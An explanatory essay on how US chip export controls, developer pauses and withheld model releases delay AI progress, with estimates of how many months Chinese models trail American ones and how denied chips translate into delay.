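# How much export controls, pauses and withheld releases delay AI, and what credit the delay earns

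## What it means to say that a decision delayed AI

A decision delays AI if it makes some capability arrive later than it otherwise would have. Three kinds of decision can do this. A government can restrict chip exports so that companies in another country lack the hardware for advanced systems. A developer can withhold a release by keeping a finished model from general use for a time, either by choice or on a government's orders. Developers can also pause, which means they stop or slow work on more capable models, regardless of what they do with existing ones. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

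A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, SpaceXAI's Grok and Google's Gemini as examples. Compute is the computing power developers use to train a model and then to run it for users. An export control is a legal requirement to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, writes these rules and decides licence applications.

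Chip controls are supposed to delay AI by limiting developers' compute, which forces them to do smaller training runs and fewer experiments. Models generally get better as training runs grow, a pattern researchers call "scaling laws", so equally capable models should arrive later under the controls. Any of these steps can fail, so counting blocked chips is not enough to estimate the delay in months.

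### Two dates and a subtraction

Take a capability specific enough that people could agree on the day it first appeared, say a model that passes 80% of a named programming test. Then:

delay = actual arrival date − counterfactual arrival date

The delay a decision causes is the date a capability actually arrives minus its counterfactual date, the day it would have arrived had the decision gone the other way. If it would have arrived in March and arrives in September, the delay is six months. If it would have arrived in September and arrives in March, the delay is minus six months, which is usually called an acceleration. Whether blame and credit should follow the sign as neatly is a moral question.

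How much a decision delayed AI depends on the alternative it is compared with. In January 2026 the US government began to consider licences for selling China the H200, a powerful chip made by Nvidia. The new policy brings Chinese models forward compared with the near-automatic refusals that came before, but still delays them compared with free trade in chips. People who quote different numbers for "the effect of export controls" may only be using different baselines.

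The aim of export controls also matters. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds it unresolved whether Washington wants to cap Chinese capability, slow it, or merely shape the conditions in which it develops. Only slowing produces a delay in the sense used here. A cap that held would permanently keep China from reaching capabilities above it, so its effect could not be measured in months.

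### Four clocks

AI arrives on at least four separate timelines, and a measure can delay one without delaying the others.

The world frontier is the best model anywhere, including models that only their developer's own staff can use. The public frontier is the best released model. The Chinese frontier is the best model that a Chinese developer has built. Wide use comes when large numbers of people and firms rely on the capability, which may be long after it first appears.

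Withholding a release delays the public frontier but does not necessarily delay the world frontier, since the developer can still use the finished model to build the next one. The essay *America First* points out that slower publication does not necessarily imply much slower internal progress. An order can also interrupt the use of a model after its release. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company switched the models off for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones. The order set back the use of a capability that had already arrived.

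Chip controls are meant to delay AI in China, and even there the effect seems to differ from one part of the industry to another. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) looked separately at chipmaking, models and deployment. The damage to chipmaking was clear. Huawei was on course to produce about 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while China had reportedly imported around a million downgraded Nvidia chips legally in 2024. As of July 2025, the paper concluded, the controls had not seriously slowed improvement in model quality. The size of the gap between Chinese and American models, and how it has changed since then, has to be measured separately.

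The controls' effect on deployment was less clear. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had to restrict access to its service after releasing its R1 model in early 2025, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. Yet media reports also suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips sat unused, many of them in badly run data centres. A shortage of good chips at the companies best able to use them could explain both, but so could poor management, in which case the controls would have had little to do with it.

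Chip controls could set the Chinese frontier back by six months without delaying AI as a whole by six months. If American developers are ahead, their models define the world frontier, so a Chinese delay does not set it back, at least not directly.

### The US chip controls, 2022 to 2026

The current controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022. According to *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a chip needed a licence for China if it could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition targeted chips built to work together by the thousand in data centres. Officials would review applications with a "presumption of denial", so the licence requirement was in practice a ban. The same package restricted chip design software, chipmaking machines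 and the components of those machines, so that China could not easily make the chips itself. It also covered products made abroad with American technology.

The controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid them by changing one. It cut the connection speed of its restricted chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). DeepSeek used the H800.

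In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that route with a new rule that dropped the connection-speed condition and kept the performance threshold (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). The rule added a limit on "performance density", roughly processing power per unit of chip area. It also required licences for sales to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, wherever they operated. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, with fewer processing cores but fast memory, which suited it to running trained models.

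In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security again targeted the supply chain, with controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need beside them. It also added 140 entities to its list of restricted organisations. The bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists "slowing" China's development of advanced AI as one of two primary objectives, so delay was official policy and not just outside analysts' interpretation of the rules.

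The US both tightened and loosened its export controls in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme meant partly to stop China from getting compute through third countries. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. On 9 April the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use as planned (NVIDIA, 2025). By August BIS had approved H20 sales to China on the condition that the US government received 15% of the proceeds. Chinese regulators had by then raised security concerns about the chip.

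In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security went further. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of the H200 and comparable chips to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance score below 21,000 and limits their memory bandwidth. Exporters must certify, among other things, that sales to China will not delay American orders and that shipments there will not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip China could legally buy.

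All of these rules applied only when a chip was sold or shipped. A Chinese company could instead rent time on chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre, and only data would enter China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the purpose of the rule of 19 November 2026 as preventing circumvention through remote computing in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence when they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 570 chips at the ceiling of the January rule (12,000,000 ÷ 21,000), a small cluster by frontier standards. Data centres that already served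 such customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Reports of its effect on Chinese developers' plans began to appear within weeks.

### The rival bound

Withheld releases and pauses raise a different difficulty, because the developer who holds back usually has competitors who do not.

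Suppose that the leading developer would reach some capability on a date *t*, and the next developer *l* months later. If the leader postpones by *p* months, the capability first appears at *t* + *p* or *t* + *l*, whichever is earlier. The postponement therefore delays the frontier by the smaller of *p* and *l*.

With *p* = 6 and *l* = 2, the frontier is delayed by two months. The rival catches up after two months, so the leader's remaining four months of restraint only change who gets there first, and the former leader ends up four months behind. Lawfare quotes Anthropic making this argument about itself, saying that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is". *How to think about slowing AI* goes further and argues that a safety-minded leader that slows down alone delays dangerous AI only slightly and makes itself irrelevant, so it can no longer slow things down later, when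 that might matter more.

The relevant lead, *l*, is the lead over the next developer *who carries on*. If the second and third developers also stop, *l* becomes the lead over the fourth. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that each company can slow its own pace but not the pace of the others. The same reasoning applies to countries. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If every American developer stopped together, *l* would become the American lead over China, and the argument would depend on how long that lead is. Bessent's remark is a reason to fear losing the lead, but it does not show that a joint pause would delay nothing.

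The bound also assumes that only the first arrival matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leading country and a follower, assumes in its baseline that the dangerous period ends once either country reaches the final milestone. The paper acknowledges that this is an assumption and describes an alternative in which each country keeps generating risk until it reaches the milestone itself. The leader's last four months of restraint should still matter to someone who worries about how many developers hold a capability, even though those months did not delay the frontier.

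The gap between a developer and its nearest rival also limits how much the developer can accelerate AI. Suppose a developer speeds up and reaches a capability six months sooner than it would have at its old pace, but only two months before its nearest rival. It has brought the capability forward by two months, because the rival would have got there by then anyway. A developer that says its pause would achieve little because rivals are close behind therefore has to accept, at least on this model, that its racing achieves little too.

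The model so far assumes that the rival keeps to its schedule whatever the leader does, but real rivals react. If the leader's postponement shifts the rival's arrival by *s* months (positive for later, negative for earlier), the frontier slips by the smaller of *p* and *l* + *s*.

| Leader postpones (*p*) | Rival is behind by (*l*) | Rival's date shifts by (*s*) | Frontier slips by |
|---|---|---|---|
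| 1 month | 2 months | 0 | 1 month |
| 6 months | 2 months | 0 | 2 months |
| 6 months | 2 months | 2 months later | 4 months |
| 6 months | 2 months | 1 month earlier | 1 month |

Imitation makes *s* positive because followers learn from what leaders publish and sell, and have less to learn from when leaders stop. *Agreements Have a Clock* models the follower's progress with a separate term for knowledge that spreads from the leading frontier. *America First* proposes measuring this effect as the share of any release by a non-American developer that depends on the public capabilities of American models. If the share is large, American restraint alone might slow everyone, though the essay describes this as speculation with little evidence.

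Competitive pressure can push *s* either way. Rivals may slow down because nobody is about to beat them, or speed up because first place is open. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. In the baseline, most of the extra incentive to race comes from the contest for the prize, and adding labs strengthens that incentive for each one. But the strength of the contest was set, rather than observed, so that racing labs put half of their compute into research. The model shows how pressure could speed everyone up, but is weaker evidence of how much it does.

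Both forces also apply when a developer speeds up. Its followers have more to copy and perhaps more reason to hurry, so it can bring the frontier forward by more than its own lead. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* objects on similar grounds to the familiar argument against pausing alone, which ignores many of the effects a pause could have on others. In the notation above, that argument assumes *s* is zero, which may be roughly right but needs to be justified.

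### One country and one history

One can usually look up the actual arrival date but not the counterfactual one, and this problem is especially bad for chip controls.

A medical trial gives a drug to some patients and withholds it from similar patients. To test export controls the same way, researchers would need a second China with the same engineers, money and government, but free to buy any chip it liked. The only China they can study has been under the controls since 2022.

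Comparing China's AI progress before and after the October 2022 controls does not help much, because so much else changed. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the rules came out, and investment in language models rose sharply around the world. A Chinese developer's progress since then reflects the controls, the boom and its own government's response to both. Chinese firms had also begun to respond before the rules came out. They were buying chipmaking equipment far beyond expected demand because they saw restrictions coming, according to CSIS's account of the 2022 rules. When firms stockpile, the shortage starts later than the rule does. The controls also kept changing. Washington tightened them repeatedly between October 2022 and November 2026, but it also loosened them during that period when it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, approved H20 sales and agreed to consider licences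 for the H200.

The delay from export controls is the difference between when Chinese models reach a given capability and when they would have reached it without the controls. The gap between American and Chinese models, the lag, doesn't measure this delay, because Chinese models might have trailed even without the controls. Suppose they trail by seven months. If they would have trailed by seven months anyway, the controls caused no delay. If they would have trailed by only two, the controls delayed them by five months.

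Some counterfactuals are more certain than others. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would have received its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the tool that prints the finest chip features, in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. This is about as certain as a counterfactual can be. AI Frontiers also suggests that SMIC would probably have bought many more machines, won more state money and become second only to Taiwan's TSMC in advanced AI chips. Each of these steps is plausible but adds a guess about what a government or a competitor would have done.

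The delay to Chinese models has to be estimated from testimony and inference, because there is no blocked delivery to start from. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek and was in a position to know, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that the bans on advanced chips were. His remark is evidence of a real obstacle, but it doesn't show whether the delay was two months or twenty. Chinese developers also found ways to do more with less hardware, partly because they had to. Without the controls, they would have had more chips but might have been slower to find some of those methods, and an estimate of the delay has to account for both effects.

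## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Between January and August 2026, the best Chinese models trailed the best released American ones by roughly four to eight months on broad tests of capability. Published estimates run from a few weeks to a year, partly because people use different tests and count the months differently.

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

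### How Epoch counts the months

The measurement starts with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. A plain average would mislead, since different models have taken different tests and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch instead fits one statistical model to all the results. As the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the fit gives every benchmark a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which is how fast scores climb as capability rises. Roughly:

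expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The models' index scores are the capability values that best reproduce the observed results, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

For each day, Epoch then takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last day on which the leading American model scored no higher. The lag is the time since that day. Scores within one point of each other count as equal.

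The longest lag was 14 months, from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 until a Chinese model passed it in May 2024. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

Epoch AI's newer scores run to 13 August 2026. Under the same rule, they give an average lag of about six months from 1 January to that date, slightly below the earlier average. Daily values ranged from 4.4 to 7.7 months.

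The daily lag figure can fall sharply in a day, as it did when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. K3 scored 157.3. American models had first passed that score on 5 March, when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro raised the American best from 156.2 to 158.6, so the lag on 16 July was 4.4 months. One day earlier, when Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was the best Chinese model, it had been 7.1 months. By 13 August it had grown back to 5.3 months, because no Chinese developer had beaten K3 and the lag was still counted from 5 March. Estimates made in the week of a big Chinese launch will therefore put the gap near its lowest.

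Epoch's estimate of K3's lag also depends too heavily on GPT-5.4 Pro's 1.2-point lead over K3. If Epoch treated that lead as a tie, it would measure the lag from the release of GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, and the lag would fall to 2.8 months. Epoch's 90% interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which is too wide to show which lag is right.

All of these numbers are backward-looking: they measure the time since the American frontier was where China is now. scaling01 also estimates the forward-looking gap, which is how long China will need to reach today's American frontier. It uses Claude Mythos Preview as the target, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and which scaling01 put at about 161 on Epoch's index. If the Chinese trend continues, China would match that score in March 2027, a lag of 11 months, compared with a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months for K3. The forward-looking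 number is closer to what "lag" should mean, because it measures how long one capability takes to reach China after it first appears. But it is a forecast, and uncertainty in the Chinese trend alone gives a range of about 9 to 14 months.

### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models for the US government. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, lagged the frontier by about eight months.

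CAISI borrows its scoring from exam research. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions, and assumes that model *i* solves task *j* with probability

*p* = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θ is the model's capability and δ the task's difficulty. A model facing a task at exactly its own level has a 50% chance. This is simpler than Epoch's formula because it has no slopes. CAISI then stretches the scale so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. A difference of 460 points means about 14 times the odds, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

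The difference was small on some tests and large on others. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a maths competition where GPT-5.5 scored 100%, and 90% against 96% on graduate-level science questions. It trailed by much more on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning (46% against 79%), PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in another language (44% against 78%), and a set of hacking challenges (32% against 71%). CAISI (2025) found a similar pattern some months earlier, when Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking slightly beat GPT-5 on one maths test but scored 40% on a cybersecurity benchmark where GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

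On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI's choice of tests therefore matters, and outsiders cannot fully check it. PortBench is CAISI's own benchmark and is not public, and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks come from a set that only a few outside parties may have seen. CAISI weights its five subject areas equally, so these two benchmarks would carry about 30% of the total if the calculation used only the nine in its results table. It used 16, so their true share may be lower. CAISI is also part of the Department of Commerce, which writes the chip rules, so it has an interest in the result.

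CAISI can partly answer this criticism because it committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it did not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Private benchmarks also have an advantage, because developers cannot train on questions they have never seen. Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models and noted that the open ones tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to public benchmarks.

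This deals with cherry-picking, but it does not show that the chosen mix fairly represents capability. The hacking challenges are better evidence for CAISI because that benchmark is public and showed the widest gap, though CAISI had to estimate DeepSeek's score on it from a subset of the tasks.

CAISI's next large evaluation covered GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Measured by release dates, GLM-5.2 trails by about six months overall and four in cyber. The overall lag is two months shorter than DeepSeek's in April, but the two evaluations are not directly comparable because the GLM-5.2 results list no test of abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek's weak points.

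Kimi K3 has had only a preliminary cyber evaluation, run by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks. The assessment does not estimate an overall lag in months.

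K3 looked much stronger in other assessments. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's top models in a front-end coding test, and that American officials had until then taken comfort in estimates of a 6 to 12 month lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. By scaling01's calculation, K3 trailed by only 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. Coding and agentic tasks, K3's strengths, make up 58% of that index. Epoch's broader index seems a better guide to general capability, though a buyer who mainly wants a coding assistant might reasonably prefer Artificial Analysis's.

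| Chinese model | Measured by | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's choice of tests | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Epoch's scores and rule | 6.5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Epoch's scores and rule | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch's scores and rule | 4.4 months |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

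CAISI and Epoch disagree less about DeepSeek V4 Pro than the table suggests. It roughly matches GPT-5 on both of their scales. CAISI reports a longer lag because it counts from GPT-5's release in August 2025, while Epoch's rule starts the count in October, when the best American score rose more than a point above V4 Pro's.

### Why a 2.7% gap says little about time

The gap sounds much smaller in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503 points on a leaderboard and led the best Chinese model by 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

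The 2.7% gap is about 40 points. Leaderboards that rank models by head-to-head comparisons generally use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 40-point lead means winning about 56% of the comparisons. The 2.7% figure means almost nothing, because an Elo scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without any change in the models.

Every percentage of this sort has the same problem. GPT-5.5 beats DeepSeek V4 Pro by 37% of its score on CAISI's scale and by 6% on Epoch's. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures of 9% for May 2026 and 6% for June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record. A reader who placed these figures after Stanford's 2.7% would think the gap had more than tripled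 in two months and then fallen back to around 3%. Stanford's own figures do not fit the headline very well either, because the gap was 0.4% in February 2025, so by this measure China was further behind a year later.

The time represented by a gap in points also depends on how fast the frontier moves. Epoch AI finds that its frontier rose by 6 points a year with ordinary language models, and has risen by 14 a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. At the old pace, a gap of 3.5 points equalled seven months, compared with three now.

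### Turning points into months

Converting a gap in points to months can go wrong even when the rate of progress is right. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared open-weight with closed models for Epoch between January and May 2026 and found an average gap of 8 points, which they equate with four months. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so people often read this as the Chinese lag too. But at 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points is 0.57 years, or about seven months.

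Most of the difference comes from how catching up is defined. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times on randomly resampled benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. An open model can therefore count as caught up even if it is probably worse. When Epoch requires the open model's best-estimate score to be strictly higher, the lag rises from four months to six.

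One month of the difference remains. Eight points in six months is a pace of 16 points a year, so the frontier was probably rising a little faster than its long-run average of 14 over that period. Dividing by 14 also assumes steady progress, but the frontier rises in steps, with each new release. The 8-point gap is itself uncertain, and Epoch's 90% interval of 7 to 11 points corresponds to a lag of 6 to 9.4 months at the long-run pace.

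Six months is the better figure for most purposes. The four-month figure applies to the narrower question of how old a closed model must be before one can confidently call it better than the best open one. It also doesn't show that the gap has nearly halved from the seven-month average for China, because Epoch used a different tie rule for each. Epoch found that open models lagged closed ones by slightly more in 2026 than the three months it had measured for January 2023 to October 2025.

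All these estimates of the lag could be too short, for two reasons. Open models do worse on private tests, which suggests that public benchmarks overstate their abilities. American developers also keep some models unreleased, and an index of released models would miss any that are stronger.

### From lag to delay

The delay is the observed lag, *L*, minus the lag China would have had without the chip controls, *L₀*:

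delay = *L* − *L₀*

This assumes that the controls did not move the American date. If they did, that shift has to be added.

The formula gives a rough upper limit on the delay. If Chinese developers would not have overtaken American ones without the controls, *L₀* is at least zero and the delay cannot exceed the lag. With a lag of about six months in 2026, a claim that the controls set Chinese models back by two years implies that China would otherwise be well ahead. The formula gives no lower limit, and the delay could even be negative if the shortage encouraged efficient methods that helped Chinese developers more than the lack of chips hurt them.

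An actual estimate requires the baseline *L₀*, ideally measured before October 2022. Epoch's series starts in January 2023, three months too late. The broadcaster DW says China was once up to five years behind, but that is far more than anything in the measured series and too loose to serve as a baseline. Release dates give a rough but more useful hint. OpenAI described GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020, and Huawei presented PanGu-α, with up to 200 billion, eleven months later. However, this comparison only matches the models by size, and a bigger model is not necessarily better.

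The lag during the first year of the controls is another clue, because Chinese developers had stockpiled hardware and could still buy Nvidia's modified chips. On Epoch AI's scores, Alibaba's Qwen-14B roughly matched a mid-2023 version of GPT-3.5 in September 2023. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT on GPT-3.5 in November 2022, so the lag was ten months if the launch version was about as good as the mid-2023 one.

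Both hints point to a lag of around a year before the controls had much effect. Using that number as *L₀* for 2026 would be wrong, because Chinese companies have since hired more people, spent more money and gained years of experience with language models. If they had also been free to buy chips, their lag might well have shrunk a great deal. The early figures make it unlikely that China was level with the United States when the controls began, but they do not show where it would be now without them.

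In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask whether American companies have enough of a lead to slow down together. That decision needs a different baseline, the gap that would exist if they did slow down. tilmanr and Schaeffer separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States, for instance through smuggled chips or distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs). The larger the American contribution, the more a slower American frontier would slow China as well. Today's lag would then understate how much room American companies have to slow down.

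### Did the controls do little, or stop China catching up?

The gap has averaged six or seven months for years. Some people infer that the controls did little, since Chinese models keep arriving after about the same delay. In the notation above, they think *L₀* is close to *L*. Others infer that the controls worked, since China would otherwise have caught up by now. They think *L₀* is close to zero.

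Some companies that could buy all the American chips they wanted also trail the frontier under Epoch's rule, which gives the first view some support. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, released on 8 July 2026, was 6.9 months behind the American frontier. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, released a day later, was 5.1 months behind. The Chinese model Kimi K3 came out the following week and was 4.4 months behind. Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April by France's leading developer, was about 13 months behind. Trailing the leaders by half a year is evidently normal for a serious AI company, even a rich one that faces no export controls.

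These companies are not a stand-in for an unrestricted China. Each has its own reasons for being behind, and the Chinese figure is the lag of the best of several developers, which should be smaller than the lag of any one of them. K3's developer might have beaten all of these companies if it had had the same hardware. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that *L₀* must be zero, or that the controls caused the whole Chinese lag.

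The second view assumes that Chinese developers would have caught up unless something held them back, and a shortage of computing power is an obvious candidate. In its favor, following is easier than leading, because a follower already knows that something can be done and often roughly how. Chinese developers also had plenty of engineers and, by their own account, enough money. But the assumption overlooks how much faster the frontier began to move. Its pace more than doubled after September 2024, so Chinese developers had to match that increase just to keep the same lag in months, and they did so while Washington was tightening export controls.

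*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Chinese developers were narrowing the gap despite having less computing power. Better methods could therefore partly make up for missing chips, though developers using those methods would presumably have done better still with more hardware.

The average lag alone isn't enough to decide between the two views, but it seems most likely that the controls cause some of the lag and the ordinary difficulty of catching up causes the rest. Changes in the lag over time could help distinguish the two causes. If a shortage of chips is holding Chinese developers back, the lag should grow as stockpiles age and training runs get larger. Up to August 2026 it had shrunk slightly instead, which is evidence against a large and growing effect from the controls. But some of the controls had loosened by then, and scaling01 suspects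 that American companies were holding back their best models, which would make the lag look smaller than it was.

The lag may have widened since. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, and listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on their developers. A lag that widened soon after the controls tightened would be better evidence for the second view than the long-run average, provided the chip rules caused the widening rather than the crackdown.

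## Converting denied chips into months

A developer with a tenth of the frontier's effective compute should trail the frontier by roughly 9 to 18 months, or by 4 to 9 months if better methods narrow that gap by a factor of three. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. The ranges are wide because estimates of how fast the frontier advances vary widely.

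To convert a blocked shipment into months of delay, analysts estimate its effect on a country's total computing power, then on the share its developers use for training and experiments, then on AI capability, and finally on the date that capability arrives. They can count American chips fairly well and Chinese ones roughly. They have partial figures for how companies divide their compute, and they estimate the last two steps mostly by extending past trends.

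### From chips to total compute

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, has published detailed estimates of the first step. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) covers the B30A, a chip for the Chinese market with about half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300 at about half the price. President Trump declined to allow its sale.

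IFP converted all chips into their equivalent in B300s. It assumed that in 2026 American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies 167,000. It also assumed that American buyers would get three quarters of the American chips not sold to China. If no chips were exported or smuggled to China, the United States would add 5.17 million, 31 times China's 167,000.

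| IFP's scenario for 2026 | US advantage in new compute |
|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 times |
| No exports, 4% of American output smuggled | 11 to 12 times |
| B30A sales at Nvidia's old share of revenue from China | about 4 times |
| Most aggressive sales by all American chip companies | China ahead by 1.1 times |

The ratio of 31 is very sensitive to smuggling because Chinese production is so small. Four percent of American output is about 276,000 B300s, more than China's entire expected production, so smuggling even that share cuts the ratio by almost two thirds.

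IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) repeated the exercise for the H200. The American advantage fell from 21–49 times with no exports to 1.2–6.7 times with unlimited sales. The no-export ratios of 21, 31 and 49 all describe the same policy but count computing power differently. Nvidia's newest chips can calculate faster but less accurately by using very short numbers, which older chips like the H200 cannot do. If American developers use that feature widely, the same chips count for up to three times as much. The rule that Washington adopted in January 2026 capped sales to China at half the American volume, so IFP's figures for unlimited sales go beyond what it allows.

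These ratios compare one year's new chips, but developers also train on the chips they already have. In October 2025, IFP estimated that the United States had about five times China's installed capacity. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a threefold lead by number and a larger one by performance. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, or about seven times as much to the United States.

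### How much Huawei can make

The least reliable number in this step is the estimate of China's own production. IFP collected five estimates of Huawei's output in 2025, which ranged from 40,000 to 146,000 B300-equivalents, or 1 to 4% of American production. Forecasts for 2026 ranged from 62,000 to 160,000, or 1 to 2%. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected Huawei's output to fall by more than half, while Bloomberg expected it to rise by two thirds.

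McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, assumed more generously that Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025, a million in 2026 and two million in 2027. Huawei would still produce less than 3% as much computing power as Nvidia, and only 1% by 2027. Doubling Huawei's output in every year raised the figure to 5% in 2025 and 2% in 2027. The percentage falls while Huawei's chip count rises because Nvidia's chips keep improving and Huawei's hardly do. Huawei itself planned for its 2026 chips to perform fewer operations per second than its best chip of 2025.

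All of these are forecasts from late 2025, and some of the output may not be repeatable. According to McGuire, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made nearly three million processor dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. IFP notes that every Huawei AI chip examined in a published teardown has contained TSMC dies and Korean memory. IFP also expected China to make enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for only about 55,000 B300-equivalents. That is below even the lowest forecast of Huawei's output, so the forecasts seem to rely on stockpiled memory or on Chinese memory makers beating IFP's expectations.

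### From total compute to training and experiments

National chip totals can mislead because individual developers train the models. CSIS argues that what matters is whether China can get enough chips to at least one developer. It judged that China could already match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and might later match clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. If Beijing gave most of the country's chips to one company, the gap between that company and its American rivals could be much smaller than the gap between the national totals.

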